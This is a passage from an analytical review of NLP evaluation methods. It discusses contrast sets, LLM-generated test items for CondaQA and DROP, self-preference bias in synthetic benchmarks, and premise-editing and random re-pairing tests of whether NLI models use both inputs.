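| Sentiment | 93.8 | 84.9 | 76.1 |
| NLI | 91.6 | 72.3 | 56.4 |
| Duplicate questions | 87.5 | 75.3 | 61.1 |

These drops are similar to the average drop of 9.8 points for classification models on the expert-written sets, and Wu and colleagues conclude that their method can replace expert editors at lower cost. The comparison is loose because the texts, the models and most of the tasks differ. Some originals must also have had several edits, which makes a set harder to pass. If each original had only one edit, a model that got 91.6% of the originals and 72.3% of the edits right would pass at least 63.9% of the pairs, but the consistency score for NLI is 56.4%.

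Wu and colleagues also chose more entailed pairs and duplicate questions to edit than pairs with other labels, because the other labels were difficult to change. LIT's grammar rules similarly could not create an entailment. A model biased towards "not a duplicate" would do well on many of the edited questions.

Labelling an NLI edit took about 36 seconds, including quality control, while Kaushik and colleagues' workers needed about two minutes to write one.

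Much of the later work on such generators aimed to produce training data. *DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) also automates the labelling. It prompts a large general-purpose language model to change phrases in an NLI example, then filters the results with a second model already trained for NLI. Smaller models trained with the edits that passed the filter did 6 points better on robustness tests and 2 points better on data from other sources than models trained without them.

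This kind of filter suits training data, where losing some good examples does little harm. It is riskier for a test set because it may remove the edits that existing models get wrong.

### Three edits to a negated sentence

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, asked whether a language model could write the test. They had the April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo recreate parts of two reading datasets and compared the results with the human-written originals. The datasets were DROP, which has questions about numbers in a paragraph, and CondaQA, which Ravichander and Marasović had helped to build.

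CondaQA tests whether a model understands what follows from a negated statement. Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović (2022), in *CONDAQA*, collected passages containing negation and had crowd workers write questions about its implications. The workers also rewrote each passage in three ways:

- A paraphrase edit keeps the meaning but removes the word or phrase that expresses the negation.
- A scope edit changes what the negation applies to.
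- An affirmative edit removes the negation from whatever it applied to.

The table shows the three edits to a sentence about a man's possessions. The original sentence and the scope edit are shortened from the workers' training example. The other two edits and the question were invented to match the definitions.

| Version | Passage | Could he still play his own guitar? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nearly all his possessions were destroyed, with the exception of a guitar and a Jaguar automobile. | Yes |
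| Paraphrase | Nearly all his possessions were destroyed, and only a guitar and a Jaguar automobile survived. | Yes |
| Scope | Nearly all his possessions, including a guitar, were destroyed, with the exception of a Jaguar automobile. | No |
| Affirmative | All his possessions were destroyed, including a guitar and a Jaguar automobile. | No |

The question stays the same while the passage changes. A model that overlooks "with the exception of" will answer "no" to the original, and one that applies the phrase to everything nearby will answer "yes" to the scope edit. The question and its four passages form a contrast set, called a bundle. Full-bundle consistency is the share of bundles in which a model answers the question correctly for all four passages.

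The difficulty of a bundle depends on the question. If the question were about the car, the answer would stay "yes" after the scope edit and change only after the affirmative edit. If the answer were the same for all four passages, a model could pass even if the edits had no effect on its output.

For DROP, GPT-4-Turbo wrote questions and made two of the kinds of edit found in the expert-written set: temporal edits, which reorder events, and compositional edits, which add reasoning steps. In one compositional example, the original question is how much more one Basquiat painting sold for in 2007 ($14.6 million) than another did in 2008 ($13,522,500). The edited question is how much more a 2016 sale ($57.3 million) brought in than those two combined, so the answer changes from $1,077,500 to $29,177,500.

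### Prompting in steps and filtering the results

Gill and colleagues first gave GPT-4-Turbo the instructions written for crowd workers. None of the first 16 scope edits was valid, that is, a coherent passage in which the negation applied to something new. Of the first 16 CondaQA questions, 3 were valid. The team then revised the prompts in rounds. One author judged 16 results after each round and a larger sample at the end.

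| Item | Valid in first round (%) | Valid in final sample (%) | Final sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA question | 18.7 | 72.8 | 114 |
| Paraphrase edit | 75.0 | 96.5 | 114 |
| Scope edit | 0.0 | 88.6 | 114 |
| Affirmative edit | 62.5 | 98.2 | 114 |
| DROP question | 62.5 | 88.7 | 115 |
| Compositional edit | 12.5 | 65.0 | 100 |
| Temporal edit | 87.5 | 86.0 | 100 |

One of the two most helpful changes was to generate more items than needed and have automatic checks discard the bad ones. For CondaQA, the checks removed questions that missed the negation, merely restated it, asked about something other than its implications, or lacked a suitable type of answer. For DROP, they removed questions that were too simple, combined several questions, or required outside knowledge.

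The other change was to divide the task into smaller steps. An affirmative edit became two jobs, finding the negation and then undoing it, and validity rose from 13 to 16 out of 16. Scope edits took ten rounds. The final method works roughly as follows:

1. GPT-4-Turbo writes questions whose answers should change if the negation comes to apply to something else. For the destroyed possessions, "Did the guitar survive?" would do.
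2. It writes several new versions of the passage.
3. The questions serve as a test of each version. If the answer is still that the guitar survived, the edit has failed and the program discards it.
4. A last check removes incoherent passages.

The 16-item checks were too small to guide these choices precisely, since each item changes the score by about 6 points. They also tended to overstate how well the winning prompt worked, as expected when a team picks the best of several noisy scores. The best prompt for CondaQA questions scored 81.2% in its round and 72.8% in the final sample, and the best one for compositional edits fell from 81.2% to 65.0%.

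Gill and colleagues rate the validity of scope and temporal edits as moderate and that of compositional edits as poor, and they recommend that people check all three types. Errors also accumulate within a bundle. If errors were independent, the four CondaQA rates would multiply to about 61%, so about two bundles in five would contain a faulty question or edit.

GPT-4-Turbo might have memorised the original questions, which were public. To check this, Gill and colleagues compared 50 generated questions from each dataset with the human-written ones for the same passage. They found no paraphrases for CondaQA and nine for DROP. Some of the nine may be coincidence, because a DROP passage can have up to 70 human-written questions.

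### Which items researchers preferred

Sixteen NLP researchers and doctoral students then compared generated items with human-written ones, which they saw in random order without being told which was which. They were asked to imagine that they were building the dataset themselves, choose the item that better fitted its specification, and flag any invalid items. The numbers of comparisons below are calculated from the published percentages.

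| Item | Generated one better | Human one better | Equally good | Equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA question | 11 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Paraphrase edit | 10 | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| Scope edit | 12 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Affirmative edit | 9 | 6 | 15 | 1 |
| DROP question | 8 | 6 | 17 | 1 |
| Compositional edit | 6 | 11 | 14 | 1 |
| All | 56 | 50 | 66 | 16 |

(The published share of wins for generated affirmative edits is 20.0%, which leaves the row 9 points short of 100%. Nine wins, or 29.0%, would complete it.)

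Overall, the researchers had no clear preference between the generated and human-written items. Gill and colleagues emphasise a second count, restricted to generated items that both the researcher and the author considered valid. In that count, the researchers preferred the generated item 49 times and the human-written one 15 times. This count is more relevant to someone who plans to screen generated items anyway, but it favours the generated items because the human-written ones were not screened in the same way.

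The judges also disagreed about what counts as valid. The researchers accepted 58.1% of the human-written CondaQA questions and 64.5% of the generated ones, while the author accepted 77.4% of the same generated questions. The researchers accepted more of the compositional edits than the author did, 78.1% compared with 53.1%. A validity rate of 65.0% or 72.8% therefore partly reflects one person's standards.

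### Testing difficulty on five models

A preference for generated items would matter little if they were too easy to reveal a model's weaknesses. Gill and colleagues tested five models from 2024 and January 2025 on valid generated items and human-written ones. For CondaQA, both sets used the same passages.

The table shows full-bundle consistency on CondaQA, in percent. In the main test, each model answered the question for all four passages in one chat. An appendix gives results with a separate chat for each passage.

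| Model | Human, one chat | Generated, one chat | Human, separate chats | Generated, separate chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 27.9 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 20.9 | 34.1 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 39.5 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 25.6 | 25.6 |

In one chat, the three OpenAI models did better on the generated bundles, by 6 to 10.5 points. Llama-3.3 did 14.8 points worse. Gill and colleagues call it the only exception to their finding that generated items are easier, although Qwen2.5 didn't benefit on this measure either. Llama-3.3 went from first place on the human bundles to last on the generated ones, and GPT-4o went from last to second. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for ranking models.

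The samples are too small to support much of this. There were 44 generated bundles, and the percentages imply that there were 43 human ones and that o3-mini passed 23 of the generated bundles and 18 of the human ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +31 percentage points. Llama-3.3's drop, from 22 of 43 human bundles to 16 of 44 generated ones, could also be due to chance. The order of the other four models on the human bundles means almost nothing, because they were within two bundles of each other.

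The results from separate chats weaken the case further. Llama-3.3 no longer leads on the human bundles and scores about the same on both kinds. o3-mini comes first on both, with a gap of 1.4 points instead of 10.4. A model that sees all four passages in one chat can compare them and notice what changed, which may have helped Llama-3.3 more with the human edits. Separate chats are closer to an ordinary contrast set, where a model sees each item alone.

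The evidence that the generated CondaQA questions are easier is somewhat stronger on the unedited passages alone. In one chat, all five models were more accurate on the generated questions, by 0.4 points (Llama-3.3) to 14.3 points (GPT-4o).

### A hard sample of DROP questions

The gaps on DROP were larger. The table gives F1 on the unedited questions and consistency on pairs of a question and its compositional edit.

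| Model | F1, human | F1, generated | Consistency, human | Consistency, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 28.0 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 34.0 | 60.0 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 60.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 22.0 | 44.0 |

There were 50 generated pairs, and the human percentages are consistent with 50 pairs too. With samples of that size, chance can be ruled out as the explanation for the difference between the two sets for GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 individually. o3-mini passed 30 human pairs and 38 generated ones, but this difference could be due to chance, since its confidence interval runs from about −2 to +34 points. The five models' results are also not independent, because all the models answered the same questions.

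These human-written questions were also unusually hard, a problem that a larger sample would not remove. GPT-4o's F1 was 61.7 on them, compared with 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the ordinary DROP test set and 84.8 on the questions generated by GPT-4-Turbo. For GPT-4o, the generated questions were therefore about as hard as typical DROP questions.

Gill and colleagues took the human questions from the expert-written contrast set, choosing those with compositional edits for the passages they were using. On the original questions behind that whole set, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama-3.3 scored 70.9. The generated questions are easier than those originals by 6.6 and 3.7 points, and easier than the human sample by 16.6 and 24.1 points. The team considered whether numerical answers, which leave no room for partial credit, could explain the difference. These made up 77% of the human sample and 61.6%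 of the full test set, but they also made up 96.6% of the generated set, which was easier, so the team rejected this as the sole cause.

Hard original questions also lower consistency. Dividing consistency by F1 roughly estimates how often a model that can answer the original question can also answer the edited one. For GPT-4-Turbo, this is about 47% on human pairs and 68% on generated ones, so the generated edits seem easier for it. For o3-mini, the figures are 81% and 84%, so most of its gap in consistency between the two sets comes from the difficulty of the original questions.

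Screening may have widened the gap on both datasets. Gill and colleagues collected three people's answers to each generated question and kept the question only if at least two agreed. Questions that people agree on are likely to be easier for models too. The human-written questions kept their published answers without this screening, so they may include more ambiguous ones. However, ambiguity can't explain most of the models' failures on CondaQA, because people passed 81.6% of the bundles in its development set.

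### Why a valid item can be easy

The validity criteria specify what an item must be about but don't require it to be difficult. A question about a negated statement is valid whether it involves one obvious implication or several that the reader has to combine.

One CondaQA passage describes Sigma Octantis, the south pole star, as more than one degree away from the pole and barely visible on a clear night. The human-written question is whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night. To answer, a reader has to consider both how faint the star is and how far it is from the pole. GPT-4-Turbo's question is whether navigators could rely on the star under cloudy skies or near city lights. Most people could answer that without the passage, and the answer would still be "no" if the passage were edited to make the star bright.

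The DROP examples include a similar contrast. For a report on an American football game, a person asked how many yards longer the last touchdown was than the first, which requires finding both lengths and subtracting. GPT-4-Turbo asked how many touchdowns Kevin Smith scored, which can be answered from the report's description of his last one as "his second of the game". But the generated question isn't always simpler. For another game, a person asked for the length of the longest field goal, while GPT-4-Turbo asked for the difference in length between two field goals.

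Gill and colleagues think the generated edits were simpler partly because the prompts kept the model close to the definition of each edit. Crowd workers read the same definitions more loosely and added their own touches. When the researchers in the preference study judged edits by the definition alone, those touches looked like faults, but they may also have made the items difficult.

The lengths of the questions are consistent with this explanation. The generated CondaQA questions average 18.35 words and the human ones 27.17. About 26% of the generated questions are longer than 20 words, compared with 68% of the human ones. In CondaQA the extra words often add a condition, as with the inexperienced sailors and the cloudless night, though a longer question isn't necessarily harder.

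Repetition could make generated items easier as well. The high share of numerical answers in the generated DROP set suggests that GPT-4-Turbo wrote a narrower range of questions. Gill and colleagues suspect that the sets contain systematic patterns that models can exploit, but they did not test for them. One way to test would be to run a model without the passages, as in the audits of image captions without the images.

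The filters are another possible cause. The check on scope edits keeps a passage only if the answers to the test questions change as expected. If a model answers them, correct but subtle edits will fail whenever the model misreads them. Gill and colleagues leave open whether their step-by-step prompts and checks made the items more valid but less difficult. Comparing the difficulty of valid items before and after filtering would help answer this.

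### Models tested on their own items

A model may also do better on items it wrote itself, which would distort comparisons between models even if the items were hard enough on average. *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) tried to measure this effect. Six language models each generated test data for six datasets, and then each model took all the tests. The tasks were to identify what a user wants, to find names in a text and to rate how similar two sentences are.

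A raw comparison would be misleading because some models write easier tests than others. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of all six models on a test from each model's score on it. Call the result n. A model's bias factor is then

bias factor = n(own test) − average of n(tests by the other models).

Suppose a model scores 0.80 on its own test, where the average is 0.70, and 0.04 above average on the other models' tests. Its bias factor is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06, a modest advantage on its own test.

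Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that smaller models favour their own data and larger ones do not, but their results give little support to this. One of the published averages, −0.095 for Llama-3-70B, is the sum of the model's six values rather than their average. The table compares the published averages with averages recalculated from the values for each dataset.

| Model | Published average | Recalculated average |
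|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.033 | +0.033 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.019 | +0.020 |
| Llama-3-70B | −0.095 | −0.016 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.038 | −0.035 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | +0.016 | +0.016 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | +0.061 | +0.062 |

After the correction, the smaller model has the higher bias factor only in the Mixtral family, and much of that difference comes from one dataset of tweets, where Mixtral-8x7B's factor was +0.223. Both Llama models did slightly worse on their own data than on other models' data. The study shows that self-preference can occur, but gives little reason to expect it from small models in particular.

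Gill and colleagues cite this study as their reason for testing models from several families. GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote the items, did not gain consistently more from them than the other models. On CondaQA bundles in one chat, it gained 6.0 points and GPT-4o gained 10.5. On DROP pairs, it gained 28 points and GPT-4o gained 26. All three OpenAI models gained on the CondaQA bundles, while Llama-3.3 and Qwen2.5 did not. Models may do better on questions written in their own family's style, but there are too few bundles to establish this without further tests.

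The concern also applies to tests of search systems. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, studied tests in which language models had written the queries, the relevance labels or both. They found bias in the results, confirmed it with a statistical model and reported that its effect could be significant. *Silencer* (2025) covers how to detect and reduce self-bias in models that write benchmarks.

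Rankings can also change for reasons other than self-preference. Maheshwari and colleagues compared the six models' rankings on generated and real data, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order. On SNIPS, a simple dataset with seven kinds of user request, the correlations were between 0.83 and 0.99. On one measure of finding names in political texts, the correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.71, depending on which model wrote the test. The team recommends averaging over tests by several models, though on that measure the average was only 0.20.

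### Human work and harder items

GPT-4-Turbo produced items for a small fraction of what crowd workers cost, but people still did much of the work. The prompts went through more than 35 rounds of revision, and one author judged over 1,300 items, counting 16 per round and the final samples. Prompting ideas that worked for one dataset often failed on the other. Gill and colleagues then paid 59 people $1,744 for 1,242 answers to the generated questions, or about $1.40 per answer. The preference study cost another $256, but building a dataset would not require that study.

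None of this work was meant to make the items harder. To do that, Gill and colleagues would have had to repeatedly revise the prompts, check validity, collect three answers per item and test the models until scores fell to the level of the human-written set. This would also have skewed the items towards the weaknesses of the models tested, a bias Gardner and colleagues had tried to avoid.

Studies of generators have tended to check one quality at a time, and *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025) criticises earlier work for not evaluating the generator fully. If a study checks only validity, readers can mistake a high validity rate for general quality, even though the study hasn't measured how difficult the items are.

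Newer systems designed to generate difficult items can produce harder ones, at least in mathematics. VeRA did so with old AIME problems, although errors in the unaudited answer keys may explain some of the drop in scores. The comparison by Gill and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because people checked every generated item and may have removed some of the hardest. A fair test of a newer generator would have people answer its items and human-written ones under the same rules, and keep or discard both by the same standard.

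## Changing the premise by hand and by random re-pairing

Partial-input baselines show that a model could do fairly well on SNLI without the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote 600 items by hand to test whether models that receive both sentences ignore one of them. Elazar and colleagues instead paired each hypothesis with a random premise from another item, which takes almost no human work. Both tests keep the sentence with the suspected artefact the same while changing the correct answer.

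### Six hundred rewritten items

Srikanth and Rudinger first compared two RoBERTa-base models, one trained on full SNLI items and the other on hypotheses alone. The full-input model scored 91% and the hypothesis-only model 70%, and the full-input model was generally more confident in the correct label. The premise therefore helps overall, but the comparison doesn't show what a model does when the premise supports one label and an artefact suggests another.

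Half of the edited items came from SNLI and half from the part of δ-NLI that builds on SNLI. A δ-NLI item has a premise, a hypothesis that the premise leaves open, and an "update" that makes the hypothesis more or less likely. For example, if the premise is that a man is sitting in a restaurant and the hypothesis is that he is eating, the update that he is browsing a menu makes the hypothesis less likely. A model that saw only the updates correctly labelled them "strengthener" or "weakener" 65% of the time.

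To select items that probably contained artefacts, the researchers kept those that at least one of two simple models had labelled correctly. One was a RoBERTa model that was given only the hypothesis (in SNLI) or the update (in δ-NLI). The other was given the whole item but used only counts of words and phrases of up to four words. One researcher then rewrote the premise of each SNLI item, or the hypothesis of each δ-NLI item, to produce a new label.

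In one SNLI item, the premise is that a girl is walking an ox through a green field, and the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the edited premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, so the label changes from contradiction to entailment. In a δ-NLI item, the update is that blackout curtains cover the windows. This weakens the hypothesis that a concert is taking place at night, but strengthens the edited hypothesis that it is taking place during the day.

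The other researcher labelled the edited items without seeing the intended labels. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for δ-NLI. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The new labels were equally common, so p_e is 1/3 for SNLI and 1/2 for δ-NLI. The two researchers therefore agreed on about 85% of the SNLI items and 88% of the δ-NLI items.

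### The label change that RoBERTa usually missed

Srikanth and Rudinger tested the full-input RoBERTa models on the edited items without further training. The table shows percentage accuracy on the SNLI items, with 50 items for each change of label.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
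| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

The average is 73%. On δ-NLI, where guessing would get 50%, RoBERTa scored 76% when a weakener became a strengthener and 75% when a strengthener became a weakener. These figures are the best of five training runs, so a typical run would have scored somewhat lower. Still, RoBERTa got about three quarters of these items right, while a model that always repeated the answer suggested by the hypothesis would fail nearly all of them. The second researcher agreed with only about 85% of the labels on the SNLI items, so some of RoBERTa's errors may come from disputed labels.

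The word-counting model scored 16% on the edited SNLI items and 24.3% on the δ-NLI items, far below chance. The rewriting had therefore not added obvious words that gave away the new label. Selection partly explains the low scores, since many items were included because this model had got the original right.

Accuracy was 42% for items changed from neutral to entailment, although the main text of the paper says it was consistently above 70%. An appendix identifies this as the hardest change and notes that the model often still answered "neutral". With 50 items, the true rate could be from about 29% to 56%, but even 56% is well below the other scores.

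RoBERTa got 90% of the items right when contradiction became entailment, so it can recognise entailment after an edit. Neutral hypotheses may be harder because they tend to add details that a caption doesn't mention. The phrase "tall human", for example, appears more than 500 times in SNLI's training data, almost always in neutral pairs. If an edited premise mentions a tall man, "A tall human standing" is true, but a model that relies on the phrase will still answer "neutral". The added details could also make these items harder for a careful reader, who has to check that every detail is true before answering "entailment". Human agreement for each type of change would help to separate these explanations, but the paper reports only the overall figures.

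Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is only a warning sign, and that using the full input is necessary for real inference but not sufficient. Their evidence supports this, at least for RoBERTa-base, but it doesn't show that artefacts have no influence on the model. The researchers attribute some of its confident mistakes to artefacts that overrode the context.

### Rewriting premises with a language model

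Srikanth and Rudinger asked whether such edits could be automated. Román Jaimes (2025) automated them for SNLI in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*. He searched the hypotheses for two-word phrases that strongly predict a label, such as "nobody is" and "is sleeping". OpenAI's gpt-5-mini then rewrote the premises, changing as few words as possible, and two language models had to approve each result.

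The model ELECTRA-Small scored 81.6% on 468 pairs of original and edited items, but its consistency was only 63.5%, so it got exactly one item right in about 36% of the pairs and neither right in fewer than 1%. This pattern would result if the model often kept the answer suggested by the hypothesis, or if the originals were so easy that nearly all the errors fell on the edited items. A hypothesis-only model scored 49.3%, with a consistency of zero.

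None of the edited items has the label "neutral", because the program changed entailment to contradiction, contradiction to entailment, and neutral to one of the other two. The set therefore can't be used to test whether a model switches to "neutral" when an edited premise no longer entails or contradicts the hypothesis.

### Drawing a premise at random

Random re-pairing makes the opposite choice and usually expects "neutral". Elazar and colleagues call their method the Counterfactual Attentiveness Test. It needs a labelled dataset whose items have two parts and a default label for parts that have nothing to do with each other. For a three-label NLI dataset, it works as follows:

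1. The model answers every item in the development set, which is a set of items held back from training.
2. The program discards the items that the model answered "neutral".
3. For each remaining item, it draws another item at random from the same set and replaces the premise with the premise of that item.
4. The model answers the new pair, and the program checks whether it has abandoned its original answer.
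5. The program does this with five random premises for each item and averages the results.

A model's attentiveness is the share of new pairs on which it changes its first answer. Suppose a model answers 1,000 items and labels 340 of them neutral. The other 660 give 3,300 new pairs. If the model changes its answer on 2,640 of these, its attentiveness is 80%.

The second step is necessary because the expected answer to a re-paired item is "neutral". If the model had already said "neutral", repeating that answer could mean either that it had read the new premise or that it had ignored both premises. Because of this step, each model takes the test on a slightly different set of items, but the results were similar when the researchers used only items on which the models had given the same original answer.

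Deleting the premise would be simpler than replacing it with a random one, but a model trained on pairs might behave oddly when given a single sentence. A random premise at least keeps the input in its usual form. For vision-language models, *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares answers with and without the image and treats the result only as a proxy for whether a model ignored the image it was given.

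The paper describes attentiveness both as how often the answer changes and as accuracy on the new items. These are the same with two labels, but with three, a switch from entailment to contradiction changes the answer and is still wrong. A model guessing at random among three labels would change its answer 67% of the time but be right only 33% of the time, which is one reason to report ordinary accuracy alongside attentiveness.

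### Why image captions break the assumption

The method assumes that two randomly chosen parts are unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 re-paired items from each of ten datasets to see whether a model that uses both parts should change its original answer. This was true of 92% to 100% of the items, depending on the dataset.

The researchers left out SNLI because "neutral" was the correct label for only 70% of the 50 re-paired items they checked. In one item, the premise describes a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard, and the hypothesis describes a person in a hat walking over rough ground with a big bag. The researchers labelled this pair a contradiction, even though the sentences came from different photographs.

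That label makes sense under SNLI's conventions. Its premises are photo captions, and the annotators generally assumed that both sentences described the same scene and, where possible, the same person. The captions also use a small vocabulary and often repeat words like "man", "woman", "boy" and "people", so two random sentences often seem to describe the same person doing incompatible things. Román Jaimes extended this convention by telling his model judges to treat the premise as a complete description of the photograph and assume that anything it didn't mention was absent. Under that rule, a random caption would contradict most hypotheses.

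If the researchers had kept SNLI and accepted only "neutral" as the answer, a model that interpreted every sentence correctly would have scored about 70% and would have appeared to be often ignoring the premise.

### Results on ten datasets

The table combines the label check with the results for models trained on each dataset. The attentiveness range covers up to 12 language models from six families for the text datasets, and two models for the two datasets with photographs. It excludes models that did no better than guessing on the ordinary task.

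| Dataset | Task | Expected answer after re-pairing | Label check (%) | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | Does a text entail a hypothesis? | not entailment | 100 | 97.0–100 |
| WANLI | NLI | neutral | 100 | 97.8–99.8 |
| MNLI | NLI | neutral | 100 | 46.9–81.8 |
| QQP | Do two questions mean the same? | not a paraphrase | 100 | 97.1–99.9 |
| PAWS | Do two sentences with similar wording mean the same? | not a paraphrase | 100 | 78.7–100 |
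| SQuAD 2.0 | Questions about a passage | no answer | 98 | 97.6–99.5 |
| DuoRC | Questions about a film plot | no answer | 100 | 96.5–98.2 |
| NewsQA | Questions about a news report | no answer | 98 | 98.9–99.7 |
| NLVR2 | Is a sentence true of two photographs? | false | 96 | 93.1–96.0 |
| VQA 2.0 | Questions about a photograph | no answer | 92 | 63.6–89.6 |

MNLI has the lowest scores among the text datasets. The lowest MNLI score, 46.9%, comes from T5-1.1-base, which had hardly learned the task. It scored 60.9% on ordinary MNLI items, only 4.5 points more than a version trained on hypotheses alone. The other 11 models range from 64.3% to 81.8%, so even the best of them kept its answer for nearly one re-paired item in five.

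On MNLI, the large version was more accurate but less attentive than the base version in five of the six model families. For example, DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.3%, while its attentiveness fell from 78.8% to 68.6%. Larger models may rely more on the hypothesis, or they may be more likely to label two unrelated statements a contradiction. If a model labels an item a contradiction before and after re-pairing, the test counts this as inattention even if the model used both premises. Separate scores for items first labelled "entailment" would be more informative, because a model that uses the premise is unlikely to keep that label when the new premise is unrelated to the hypothesis.

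On VQA 2.0, a model called BLIP changed its answer 65.1% of the time when the program replaced the photograph and 89.6% of the time when it replaced the question. The paper says that models are more attentive to images than to text, but by its own definition these results show more attention to text. Part of the gap arises because in 4 of the 25 checked items with a new photograph, the correct answer to a yes-or-no question was still "no", so the model was right to keep it. If that rate holds generally, an attentive model would change its answer for about 84% of new photographs, 19 points more than BLIP did.

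### Partial-input scores and attentiveness

Elazar and colleagues also trained partial-input models on these datasets. If a strong partial-input baseline meant that ordinary models ignored the rest of the input, ordinary models should use the rest least on the datasets with the highest baselines. The table shows percentage scores for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Most frequent answer | Best partial-input model | Attentiveness of full-input models |
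|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 55.8 | 58.6 | 78.7–100 |
| QQP | 63.2 | 78.8 | 97.1–99.9 |
| MNLI | 35.4 | 61.7 | 46.9–81.8 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 33.4 | 98.5 | 97.6–99.5 |

MNLI fits the prediction, but SQuAD 2.0 doesn't. Its partial-input models scored up to 98.5% on questions without the right passage, yet the full-input models nearly always detected when the passage was wrong. One likely reason is that SQuAD 2.0 contains many questions that the passage can't answer. A model trained on it has to learn to identify these questions as unanswerable, which is what the test requires.

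However, the 98.5% may largely measure how easy it is to find a phrase that doesn't belong. The model needed a passage to pick an answer from, so the researchers gave it a random one with the correct answer inserted at a random position. The QQP results support the same point without this complication. With only one question of each pair, accuracy was 78.8%, about 16 points above always giving the most frequent answer, but the full-input models were at least 97% attentive.

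The reverse happened on PAWS. The RoBERTa-large model trained on single sentences did no better than always giving the most frequent answer, so it had found no useful artefact. Yet the full-input version still labelled 21% of the re-paired items as paraphrases. This may be because the two sentences of a PAWS pair share most of their words, so a model trained only on PAWS has no chance to learn how to label unrelated sentences.

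### GPT-3 with more examples in the prompt

The researchers also tested models that learn the task from the prompt alone. They gave GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) instructions and between zero and nine solved MNLI examples, with equal numbers for each of the three labels.

| Solved examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.7 | 92.9 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 66.0 |
| 6 | 76.3 | 62.5 |
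| 9 | 77.4 | 62.0 |

Accuracy rose by almost 24 points while attentiveness fell by 31, and most of each change came with the first three examples. Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have been trained on MNLI and memorised its labels. Memorisation doesn't explain the pattern very well, because the same model, with the same training, scored only 53.7% without the examples.

The high attentiveness without examples may be misleading. A model that predicts "neutral" too often scores well, because the test drops the original items it labels neutral and expects "neutral" for the new ones. If the examples led GPT-3 to use the other two labels more often, its accuracy could rise and its attentiveness fall without any change in how it used the premise. Checking how often it gave each label would help settle this.

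A model can be highly attentive on MNLI. Flan-T5-XL, which had been trained to follow instructions on 1,836 tasks, scored 89.5% without examples and was 98.9% attentive. T5-3B, whose training had also covered many standard datasets, was slightly more accurate (91.1%) but only 70.5% attentive.

### Passing the test by counting shared words

The correct response to a re-paired item is always the default label, a weakness that LIT's label-changing grammar rules share. A model can pass the re-paired items by learning that unrelated sentences get the default label and recognising them by their vocabulary.

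Suppose a rule answers "entailment" when two sentences share most of their words and "neutral" otherwise. It wrongly answers "entailment" for the premise "The lawyer thanked the judge" and the hypothesis "The judge thanked the lawyer". If a program replaces the premise with "A storm closed the airport", the answer changes to "neutral", so the rule counts as attentive. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model relying on word overlap could score almost perfectly on attentiveness, and they say that attentiveness should accompany accuracy, not replace it.

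The RTE results may be an example. BERT-base got only 65.3% of ordinary RTE items right, compared with 52.7% for always giving the most frequent answer, but it was 99.8% attentive. A model this poor at judging entailment is unlikely to have rejected the random premises by understanding them.

A stricter kind of re-pairing keeps some of the shared words. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) used a dataset in which the premise and hypothesis name the same two people, places or things. They replaced only the relation between the names in the premise. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis remained "George Bush is a politician from Texas". A model can therefore no longer use mismatched names to tell that the sentences don't belong together. However, the expected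 label is less reliable. In a manual check, 86.6% of the new premises did not entail the hypothesis, 9.6% did, and the rest were undecided.

The researchers also asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, without showing it a premise. Text-davinci-003 wrongly classified the new premise as entailing the hypothesis 41.3% of the time for hypotheses it classified as true, compared with 18.8% for other hypotheses. Mislabelled items could explain this gap only if they were concentrated among the hypotheses the model classified as true. LLaMA-65B and PaLM-540B were also about twice as likely to make this mistake on hypotheses they classified as true. Telling text-davinci-003 to ignore whether the statements were true reduced its error rate on these hypotheses only from 41.3% to 39.0%.

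Elazar and colleagues found this same model to be between 99.5% and 100% attentive on RTE. The datasets and prompts differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a wholly unrelated premise is much easier to reject than one about the same people and places. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the shortcut comes from facts a model picked up in its general training, whereas the hypothesis-only baseline exploits artefacts in the dataset.

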